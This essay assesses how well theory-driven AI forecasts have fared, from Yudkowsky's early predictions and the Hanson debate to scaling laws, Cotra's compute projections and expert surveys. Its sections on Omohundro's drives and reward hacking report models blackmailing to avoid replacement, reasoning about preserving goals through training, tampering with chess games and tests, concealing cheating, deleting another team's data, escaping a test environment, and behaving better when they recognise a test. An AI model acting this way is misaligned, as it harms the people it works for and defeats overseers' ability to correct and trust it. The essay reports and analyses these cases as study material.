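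### Garfinkel's list of errors

Yudkowsky took up these ideas in the 1990s. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread the view that advanced AI could kill everyone. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought it almost certainly would.

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) listed six errors to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's probabilities special weight. Two were forecasts by Yudkowsky that clearly failed, one that nanotechnology would probably cause human extinction soon and the other that his own small team would build superhuman AI. The next three, which Garfinkel called more disputable, were Yudkowsky's picture of sudden AI progress from a small project, his confidence in the risk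 arguments he had developed by the early 2010s, and his later use of "coherence arguments". These use theorems about rational choice to argue that a capable AI will pursue goals consistently, and critics reply that the theorems place little or no restriction on how an AI behaves. The sixth was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken the other five into account.

Garfinkel said that he had picked out poor predictions and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. He later explained that he meant the examples to match the main beliefs that had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. This partly answers the charge of cherry-picking, since being wrong about a belief central to one's work matters more than being wrong in passing.

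Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that a mixed record is "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He wrote that people with cleaner records had mostly made no big claims. Garfinkel replied that whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker is a different question from whether to adopt his probabilities.

### Seed AI

In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it virtually certain that somebody would misuse it, perhaps destroying the planet, so he was in a hurry to build a superintelligence first.

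Yudkowsky wrote *The Plan to Singularity* at about this time. It describes how to bring about a singularity. Programmers would write a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code. It would then enhance itself until it could decide what to do next. The plan set a target date of 2010, with 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky described this as a deadline for reaching the singularity before more destructive technologies arrived, and said it was not the most likely date.

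In 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast that his team's AI would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". He later explained that he got the wide range by extending his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, in both directions until dates outside it seemed unlikely. No such AI existed by 2020.

The forecast relied on Good's argument and on the theory that general intelligence has a design that a few people could understand well enough to write down. The institute began work on a new programming language for this purpose, Flare, which according to its documentation would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Yudkowsky also wrote long papers on the components of a mind. By Garfinkel's account, he still thought in about 2005 that with an improved version of this theory, the project might need only very few people, all of them brilliant.

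Flare never became a working tool for building AI, and Garfinkel knows of no promising later work that builds on the papers. Developers now use AI to help build better AI, but they use neural networks that got their abilities from training rather than from a hand-written seed.

Yudkowsky has disowned this period, telling readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person" with the same name. This is a reasonable request, since he was very young. But Garfinkel points out that when Yudkowsky has discussed his early mistakes, he has mainly regretted not seeing how hard it would be to make the AI safe. Thinking that he nearly knew how to build one was a separate mistake, and the views of about 2005 fall outside the period he disowned.

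### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts. They later published the posts as a book, with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky expected what he called "FOOM", a fast and local jump in the ability of a single AI. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, quotes his definition of "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

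At the 2011 debate he described the scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". (Garfinkel dates the phrase to 2008.) A small team, much like other AI projects of the time, comes up with some deep new insights. The team goes down to its basement, works for a while and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel found four main reasons for this in the debate:

- A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind cannot need much information.
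- The brain does not look very complicated compared with, say, a computer operating system.
- A small change in brain architecture seems to separate humans from chimpanzees, and there is no science in which chimpanzees do better because they know more relevant facts.
- Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced the human mind.

Garfinkel replied that a short program can still need an enormous amount of computation, and this proved to be the weak point in Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky was right about the length of the program, since the code for training a large language model is short. But training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. A 2008 desktop computer performing 50 billion operations a second would have needed about 200,000 years to do that many.

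Garfinkel makes Yudkowsky sound more extreme than he was by writing in the main text that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly grow by 20 orders of magnitude within little more than a week. Hanson had brought up that number, and Yudkowsky replied that it "doesn't sound right" except for the very end of the process, after the AI had nanotechnology. He allowed "some number of years" for bringing the AI to the critical point. Garfinkel quotes this reply in a footnote and says, fairly, that even half as many orders of magnitude would be an extreme forecast.

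Hanson expected many organisations to make gradual progress and benefit from one another's improvements. He also thought an AI's knowledge would matter more than clever design. But some of his own judgments were wrong, including his praise for Cyc, Lenat's hand-written database of common-sense knowledge.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising approach? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky was right |
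| Will AI come before computer simulations of whole human brains? | Yes | Probably not | Yudkowsky looks right |
| Will one simple design work for many tasks? | Yes | No, it will take many specialised modules | Mostly Yudkowsky |
| How much do computing power and data matter? | Much less than insight | A great deal | Hanson was right |
| Who will lead? | Possibly one small team | A broad industry | Hanson, so far |
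| Will one AI race ahead within weeks? | Likely | Very unlikely | It has not happened |

Yudkowsky claimed in 2021 that his predictions had fared better than Hanson's. As evidence he often cites AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that in 2017 surpassed every human go player after a few days of playing against itself, without studying human games. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concluded that Hanson's predictions had fared a little better, though one reader quoted below it suspected that it interpreted them in ways Hanson would not have accepted.

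Which questions each man won matters more than how many. The basement scenario depends on the fourth and fifth rows. If progress takes huge data centres and many companies are close behind the leader, a small team is unlikely to take the world by surprise. Hanson's misses don't make that scenario more plausible. A defender of Yudkowsky can still say that the scenario concerns an AI able to do AI research without people, and that the last row remains open until one exists. The speed of the jump does remain an open question, but this is a weaker defence of the basement, since by late 2026 the most capable systems all came from large and expensive laboratories.

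### Scepticism about neural networks

In posts from the same period, Yudkowsky ridiculed the enthusiasm for neural networks. He described them as the idea that everyone outside the field considered revolutionary, although it had existed for three decades without producing general intelligence. "I'm no fan of neurons," he wrote to one commenter. He thought that a standard artificial network resembled biology about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim". He wrote that when people build something parallel and complicated like the brain and expect intelligence to emerge, "nothing happens", and he saw no reason why it should.

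In 2008 he wrote that traditional symbolic AI systems would not become generally intelligent "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon". He wanted a design whose builders understood why it worked. One project he praised used a neural network to control a robot, but the network had only about 20 neurons, and the researchers had given each one its own name and equation.

The essayist Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2020 that scaling would go much further, has defended Eliezer Yudkowsky. Gwern says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, but objected mainly that nobody could see how they reached their decisions, which would make them very hard to trust with great power. In Gwern's view, Yudkowsky was wrong only about timing, which almost everyone else also got wrong. In 2008 the laboratories most enthusiastic about neural networks had little to show beyond recognizing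 handwritten digits. The one exception Gwern names is Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s.

Good evidence supports part of this defence. In a 2008 paper, Yudkowsky called neural networks opaque and described a "nightmare scenario" in which the world had a catalogue of powerful AI techniques, none of which could be used to build a safe AI. This fairly describes what safety researchers now worry about.

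In an online discussion of one of Yudkowsky's posts, a critic collected his remarks about voodoo dolls and ageing fashions and asked whether anyone who foresaw the success of neural networks could have written them. A defender suggested that Yudkowsky might have kept quiet about a promising but dangerous method. That defence does not fit the posts because, as the critic answered, a person with that motive would not mention the method at all. The defender, who had never claimed that Yudkowsky foresaw the success of neural networks, agreed that the posts were evidence against Yudkowsky's judgement of which methods would work.

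The critic was right, and Yudkowsky's error was about more than timing. Gwern thinks it was always obvious that neural networks must be able to produce general intelligence, because human brains are neural networks. Yudkowsky had considered that argument and rejected it. He held that one shared property, such as being massively parallel, gives no reason to expect others, and that the brain's abilities might come from a long process of natural selection and have nothing to do with neurons. This is logically correct, but he wrongly assumed that people building AI would therefore have to supply the missing structure through their own understanding, when training could supply it.

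### Doubts about scaling and science

In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed GPT-3 in a written conversation that MIRI published. Yudkowsky granted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on it at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, because Amodei had made "something like an advance prediction about it". But Yudkowsky was not persuaded that developers could "straightforwardly extend the GPT architecture" to 300 trillion parameters (about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had), train it on ten trillion samples and get human-equivalent performance.

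Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions, between about 2008 and 2015, of what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. "Not especially that come to mind," he replied, adding that his model of the future did not imply he should be able to. He and his colleagues often compare this to chess, where anyone can predict that a much stronger player will win without being able to predict the player's individual moves. People trust that prediction because they have watched strong players win many games. There is no such record for superintelligent machines, which limits the comparison.

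Ngo and Yudkowsky then tried to find a disagreement that a test could settle. Ngo argued that before AI was generally intelligent, it would be better at research than a person of low intelligence. He said that such a person already has whatever separates human minds from those of chimpanzees, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the AI's limits fell in the small gap between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky answered that the limits probably fell below the person of low intelligence, which Ngo called a strong prediction.

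Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was "basically just Not Science Yet". Ngo asked about a future version that could hold its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that if it was repeating points it had read, this would show no more scientific talent than memorizing and paraphrasing do. Ngo observed that this made the disagreement harder to test. Yudkowsky trusted academic reviewers so little that even a well-reviewed paper by an AI would not have counted as evidence against his view.

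Nobody has tested the claim about scaling in its literal form. Developers have trained models on more than ten trillion pieces of text, but none has announced a network with anything near 300 trillion parameters. They also added reinforcement learning rather than only extending GPT-3. Yudkowsky said in the conversation that he expected general intelligence to need something besides more layers, and a defender can argue that reinforcement learning qualifies. That reading is generous, since he seems to have had a different kind of design in mind.

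His doubts about science have held up less well. The AI-written proofs of late 2026 contain arguments that no one had made before, which meets the standard he set when he asked whether the model's points would be new. Human mathematicians directed some of that work, and models did badly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, so he may still be right that some kinds of research need something more. But GPT-3's successors are clearly far beyond the level at which he expected them to stop.

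He also said it would be "quite weird" to spend a long time with AIs that could converse like people and run their own companies but were still not much good at science. About four years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the AI-written proofs of late 2026, so this was one of his better intuitions if four years does not count as a long time.

Yudkowsky has conceded some of this. In the 2021 conversation he said the range from a "village idiot" to Einstein was a little broader than he used to think, because go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to the top. In 2023 he told Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was "a bit smarter than I thought this technology was going to scale to".

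### The Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky did better in a forecast about a specific event. In 2021 he argued with Paul Christiano, who had led AI safety research at OpenAI and expected AI to transform the world through fast but fairly continuous progress. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including spending on AI and the growth of machine translation. Yudkowsky replied that they would probably agree about most near-term trends. He said he expected "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", while Christiano expected smooth growth to end the world smoothly.

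Yudkowsky and Christiano found that they disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky gave a probability of more than 16 per cent that by the end of 2025 an AI would be able to win a gold medal, while Christiano gave less than 8 per cent. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Christiano had also given a probability of less than 4 per cent that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the contests up to 2025. That did not happen in 2025, when both models solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth.

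Longterm Wiki marks Yudkowsky's forecast as correct. This is too generous, since he gave odds of up to five to one against a gold medal. But he gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did, so a reader who trusted them equally beforehand, and who takes both figures at face value, should now consider Yudkowsky's view about twice as likely as Christiano's. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit, which is equivalent to this factor of two.

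This fully counts as an advance prediction, since both men stated numbers before the event, the numbers differed, and the outcome was clear. It is hard to say which theory it supports, because Yudkowsky did not derive his figure from the idea of an intelligence explosion. At most, the figure followed from a general expectation that AI progress will sometimes be abrupt, and one surprise over four years is limited evidence for that.

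### Whether AI would understand human values

People later disputed what the early arguments had predicted. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that writers at MIRI had expected it to be very hard to give a machine a usable account of what people value. By then a user could describe a situation to GPT-4 and get a sensible judgement of whether the outcome was good. Barnett concluded that this part of the problem had proved easier than the MIRI writers had expected, and that they should say so.

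His evidence included Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", which describes an imaginary device that can bring about any outcome you specify. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. You could add that she must be alive, but then she might be badly injured, and so on. Yudkowsky argued that no short list of conditions captures everything you care about.

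Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that Barnett had confused understanding human values with caring about them. They said they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, because it would understand nearly everything, and that the hard part was making it care about them. A con artist understands what his victims want, and this makes him more dangerous. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay denying that he had expected machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values.

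The older texts support the reply. In 2013 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, published an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that pursues the goal of making people happy by putting electrodes in their brains. "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant," Bostrom wrote, but it would still pursue the goal its programmers had given it. These writers did not forecast that machines would fail to understand human values, so GPT-4's grasp of those values does not prove them wrong on this point.

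Barnett, however, had said that he was not accusing them of it, and his actual argument is harder to answer. In the older picture, programmers had to specify the goal while the AI was still too limited to understand what they wanted, and by the time it did understand, it might be too powerful to correct. Bostrom therefore saw the need to define a word like "happiness" in terms a computer can use as a serious obstacle. Today's models understood such words before they were powerful enough to resist correction, so developers can describe good behaviour in plain English and have one model judge another's answers during training.

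That removes an obstacle the early writers took seriously, in a way they had not predicted. It does not settle whether training on such judgements makes a model care about what it understands or only teaches it what its judges reward. Yudkowsky's argument was mainly about the difficulty of making a model care. Neither he nor his critics had written down beforehand what a model like GPT-4 should be able to do if they were right, so in 2023 they could still disagree about what the theory had predicted.

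## Theoretical predictions that came true and how other forecasting methods did

Failed predictions alone can't show that theories are a bad guide to AI. Some theories forecast well, and people who tried to forecast without a theory of intelligence also made large mistakes. One of the successes concerned text prediction, the skill Bender and Koller gave the octopus in their thought experiment. They thought this skill could not lead to understanding.

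### Compression as a test of intelligence

A program that compresses text gives short codes to whatever is likely to come next. If it assigns the next character probability p, the best code for that character takes −log₂ p bits. A character with probability one half takes one bit, and one with probability 1 in 1,000 takes about ten. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. Shannon estimated in 1950 that written English carries about one bit of information per character.

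The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, argued that ideal compression would be equivalent to passing Turing's conversation test. Suppose a program knows how probable every possible text is. It can then work out the probability of any reply to any conversation:

P(reply | conversation) = P(conversation followed by reply) / P(conversation).

If it chooses its replies with these probabilities, it will answer as people do, and no judge can tell the difference.

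A machine can pass the Turing test without compressing text perfectly, as Mahoney showed in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). The judge has only a rough idea of how people answer. Let J(x) be the probability the judge assigns to an answer x. If answers occur with probabilities P(x), the judge's average surprise is −Σ P(x) log J(x). The machine wins if its answers surprise the judge less than the human's do, so it can win without answering exactly as people would.

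The claim about a perfect predictor is close to a tautology. A forecast about real machines needs the auxiliary assumption that imperfect predictors gain useful abilities as they improve, when they might have improved only at spelling and style. One reason to expect useful abilities is that predicting some words requires a calculation, such as adding up the items on a restaurant bill to predict the total.

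This assumption turned out to be right. Mahoney argued that a good enough model of text would solve problems such as translation and speech recognition, which most researchers then treated separately. Two decades later, GPT-3 could translate even though its developers had trained it only to predict text.

The theory was less useful as practical advice. Marcus Hutter, who had developed a mathematical theory of an ideal agent that relies on prediction, launched a prize in 2006 for compressing text from Wikipedia. Its rules add the size of the decompression program to the size of the compressed file. The original text is now one gigabyte, while GPT-3's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The rule prevents contestants from hiding the text inside the program, but it also confined them to small models while most of the progress came from large ones.

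Combining the theory with measured trends also produced at least one misleading number. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu's method for estimating how long a model's text can get before an ideal judge detects it. If the model's average error per token exceeds a perfect predictor's by ε, the judge's odds that a machine wrote the text grow by a factor of about e^ε with each token. With an ε of 0.01, the odds reach 100 to 1 after about 460 tokens, or roughly a page. To go undetected for a 10,000-token paper, the model needs an ε about 22 times smaller. According to a fit that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, halving this excess error takes roughly 90 times the computation, so a 22-fold cut takes about 500 million times as much.

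Liu concluded that a scaled-up GPT able to write human-like science papers would cost about 200 years of the world's economic output. Less than three years later, AI systems were proving famous conjectures. The calculation may be correct about the cost of imitating human papers, but a proof can be valuable even if readers can tell that a machine wrote it. Developers also improved their models by rewarding correct answers, which need not make the models better at imitating human text.

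### Theory and trend in the scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that neural networks will become generally capable if developers keep scaling them up. Part of it is a measured trend. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its parameters, training data and computation increase.

But the curve covers only prediction error, and you cannot infer from it whether a model with 10 per cent less error can write a working program. To forecast abilities, people who believed in scaling also needed something like Mahoney's claim that better prediction brings intelligence with it. The scaling hypothesis combined a trend with a theory about what the trend meant, and it was the theory that critics such as Marcus rejected.

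The scaling hypothesis has done well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that the scaling laws have mostly held, although two trends sped up. The size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of tasks that models could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers let them do more computation before answering. The second change is slight evidence against the strongest version of the hypothesis, which held that enlarging the original kind of training run would be enough.

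As a journalist in 2015, Matthews criticised people at an effective altruism conference for worrying about a technology that did not exist. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he says he now thinks their heavy use of a priori reasoning worked "shockingly well". He adds that such speculation often goes wrong, citing the Extropians, a futurist group with a poor record. He credits the people he criticised with a broad prediction, that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously. Many who shared it, including Yudkowsky, were wrong about how anyone would build AI.

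### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, made a prediction about goal-directed agents in general. He argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully. Consider a machine whose only goal is to win at chess:

1. It chooses whatever actions it expects to lead to the most wins.
2. It will win no more games if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that.
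3. If somebody gives it a different goal, it will stop trying to win, so it has a reason to protect its present goal.
4. More computing power would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire some.

Almost any other goal could replace chess in this argument. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and expected them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

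Armstrong and colleagues found it nearly certain that an AI could develop such drives, but thought the claim that most would do so needed more assumptions. People are a possible counterexample, since they have goals, yet many turn down powerful careers or avoid learning to think more clearly. Omohundro also expected an AI to make its choices more consistent because others can exploit an inconsistent agent. Armstrong and colleagues replied that people are inconsistent but seldom lose much as a result. They added that an AI might see a risk of losing some of its values if it reduced them to a single formula. Even an AI that has the drives is dangerous only if they are strong enough to override its other concerns.

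The best-known evidence on self-protection comes from an experiment published by Anthropic in June 2025. Researchers put models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs. This fits the second step of the argument, but the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement.

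Evidence on goal protection came from a less contrived setting. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that the Chinese model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its outputs, so a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be when deciding what to do. They noticed this while reviewing standard tests of the model for the safety organisation Apollo Research, none of which mentioned training or future models.

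Omohundro's third step implies this kind of reasoning, and it appeared without anyone trying to produce it. That is good evidence for the weaker thesis that such tendencies can emerge. It gives the stronger thesis little support, because the model reasoned this way only occasionally and seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and so keep those goals.

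### Machines that exploit flaws in their targets

An older expectation is that a system optimised for an objective will exploit any difference between that objective and what people wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of this in 1960, and examples appeared later. In the early 1980s, a rule in Lenat's program Eurisko earned a high rating by listing itself among those responsible for other successful rules. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle, hitting the same few targets, and never finished the race.

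Researchers now call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In recent examples, the models understand the task well. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 had to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for it. It won no games fairly but tampered with the game in 88 per cent of runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board (Ward, 2026, *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*). In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models it had given cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

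The most systematic comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds figures of 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7.

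As the old theory predicted, such behaviour is common and persists in systems that understand what people want. But in these figures some of the most capable models cheated least, which does not fit a natural extension of the theory, that more capable systems will cheat more because they are better at finding flaws. Omohundro can plausibly explain low rates by saying that developers counteracted the tendency, but this explanation also means that a low rate could hardly have counted against his prediction.

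One of Omohundro's predictions fits the evidence poorly. He expected almost all systems to protect their measures of success from corruption, because a chess machine that falsified its own record of wins would stop trying to win. An agent that edits a test to pass it corrupts that measure itself. A defender can say that the agent's real goal is to pass the test. If so, training gave it a different goal from the one in its instructions, and Omohundro's argument doesn't explain how that happens because it starts with a system that already has its goal.

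### Rival explanations

These behaviours are weaker support for the theories if something else caused them, such as imitation. Language models were trained on many stories about machines that resist being switched off, as well as academic papers predicting it. A model that continues such a story in the expected way would appear to have the drives, even if its behaviour had nothing to do with the reasons Omohundro gave. Imitation is a serious alternative explanation for the blackmail experiment, because the scenario resembles the plot of a thriller. It cannot explain reward hacking in general, because Eurisko and the boat-racing program did not learn from text.

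Imitation of other agents is easier to test. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Copying spreads cheating but isn't its only source. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had a teammate to copy.

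Training is another explanation. If a model cheats successfully during reinforcement learning, it becomes more likely to cheat again. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that GLM-5.3's reasoning grew out of a similar habit of working out how developers would grade it. This explanation supports the old expectation about flawed targets, since the model learns to exploit the flaw during training. It fits Omohundro's theory less well, because he expected the drives in advanced systems of any design. If the drives depend on how developers trained the model, they should be rarer in models trained differently.

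Critics can also object that the tests are artificial. An unwinnable chess game encourages cheating, and a model may treat it as a puzzle. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one test telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's hardly changed (57 to 53). peralice calls these results very tentative. If they hold up, artificial tests can also make a model look better than it is, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it.

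Agents have also cheated outside such tests. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, of which it classes 217 as reward hacking and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified these reports, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave because people seldom post about agents that behave well, but they are enough to show that the problem also occurs outside laboratories.

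### Projections from computing power

Other forecasters tried to avoid theories of intelligence by projecting the growth of computing power. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a supercomputer to match this by about 2010, and one did in 2008.

Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) treats Moravec's prediction as a failed forecast of human-level AI in 2010. That is unfair, because Moravec titled the relevant part of his book "Human Equivalence in 40 Years", which means 2028. He thought progress depended on the cheaper computers that most researchers could use. Yudkowsky makes a better general objection, which is that the date depends on how much people know about building minds and how much computing power they need at that level of knowledge, as well as on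 how much computing power exists, which is all that Moravec's graph covered.

Shane Legg made a similar forecast before he co-founded DeepMind. In 2009, relying heavily on the growth of computing, he gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the average of his estimates. People still disagree about whether today's systems qualify, but both men's forecasts look much more accurate than those of most of their contemporaries.

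Ray Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues split the predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to check them. The volunteers rated the statements true or weakly true in 42 per cent of their assessments and false or weakly false in 46 per cent. This is impressive for such specific claims made ten years ahead. But Kurzweil greatly overrated his record, counting 102 out of 108 predictions as correct in one review and 127 out of 147 in another.

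### Why Cotra's estimate came out late

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, produced the most detailed projection of this kind. She used several methods to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI, including one based on the computing power of the brain, and then estimated when developers could afford it. Her estimates centred on the 2050s, which now looks far too late.

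She measured progress in effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If it grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is

years = log(needed ÷ available) / log(g).

Astral Codex Ten, drawing on a review by John Crox, compares the growth she expected with Epoch AI's later measurements.

| Growth per year | Cotra | Measured |
|---|---|---|
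| Computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective computation | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

If the gap between 2020's models and human-level AI was a factor of a trillion, closing it would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. By contrast, a tenfold mistake about the computation needed would have moved her date by less than two years. Critics spent much of their effort on her comparisons with the brain and evolution, where mistakes mattered less.

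Cotra took her figure for efficiency mainly from a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Efficiency therefore grew 1.7-fold a year, a rate she adjusted downwards. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of her model. But she gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. That was too confident, because her model was so sensitive to a number she had barely studied.

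Yudkowsky had argued at the time that her dates were too late because, if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones before then. He was right that the dates were too late, but the reason was that existing methods improved faster than she had assumed.

### Surveys, superforecasters and company leaders

Expert surveys have had uneven results. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers and found that six milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast and six later. Respondents to a 2022 repeat of the survey did far worse. They expected five of the milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached them about three months after the survey. They also expected AI to take until 2027 to reach a level of poker play it had already reached in 2019. Alexander suspects that people name a waiting time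 that sounds reasonable whatever the year, which would make the 2016 survey's accuracy partly luck.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts of AI progress with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, expecting within six months what took between six and 18.

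| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
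| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First AI solution to a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | 2026 |

Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd guessed that it would fall about halfway back to the older rate. It did not, and he blames part of his error on that guess. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

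Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to one survey expected a score of 40 per cent on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7 per cent. On a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6 per cent. The largest miss was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was again too low.

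*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than almost any other forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75 per cent in July. So far this mostly tests their reading of trends. The scenario also predicts that once AI can do all the programming in AI research, it will reach superintelligence within about a year. That prediction depends on a theory much like I. J. Good's, and at 65 per cent of the original pace it would not come due until between late 2027 and mid-2029.

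## What the record implies for today's abstract arguments about AI risk

The best-known argument that AI could wipe out humanity is also a theory-driven prediction. It is an abstract-model risk argument, meaning that it starts from a general model of goal-pursuing agents rather than from the observed behaviour of particular systems. On this model, a sufficiently capable AI will pursue some goal consistently, and training gives developers little control over which goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if people cannot interfere, so the AI will take control away from them.

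The history of failed forecasts suggests an obvious objection, the argument from past failure:

1. Most confident forecasts based on theories of intelligence have failed.
2. Abstract-model risk arguments are forecasts of this kind.
3. If most forecasts of a kind have failed, a new one deserves much less confidence than its author has in it, unless there is a special reason to trust it.
4. Abstract-model risk arguments therefore deserve much less confidence than their authors have in them.

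The record of failed predictions is a reason to be less confident in abstract arguments about AI risk, and the possibility that those arguments are right doesn't rebut this. The objection is to estimates like Yudkowsky's, which puts the chance of disaster close to 100 per cent.

### How many of the forecasts really failed

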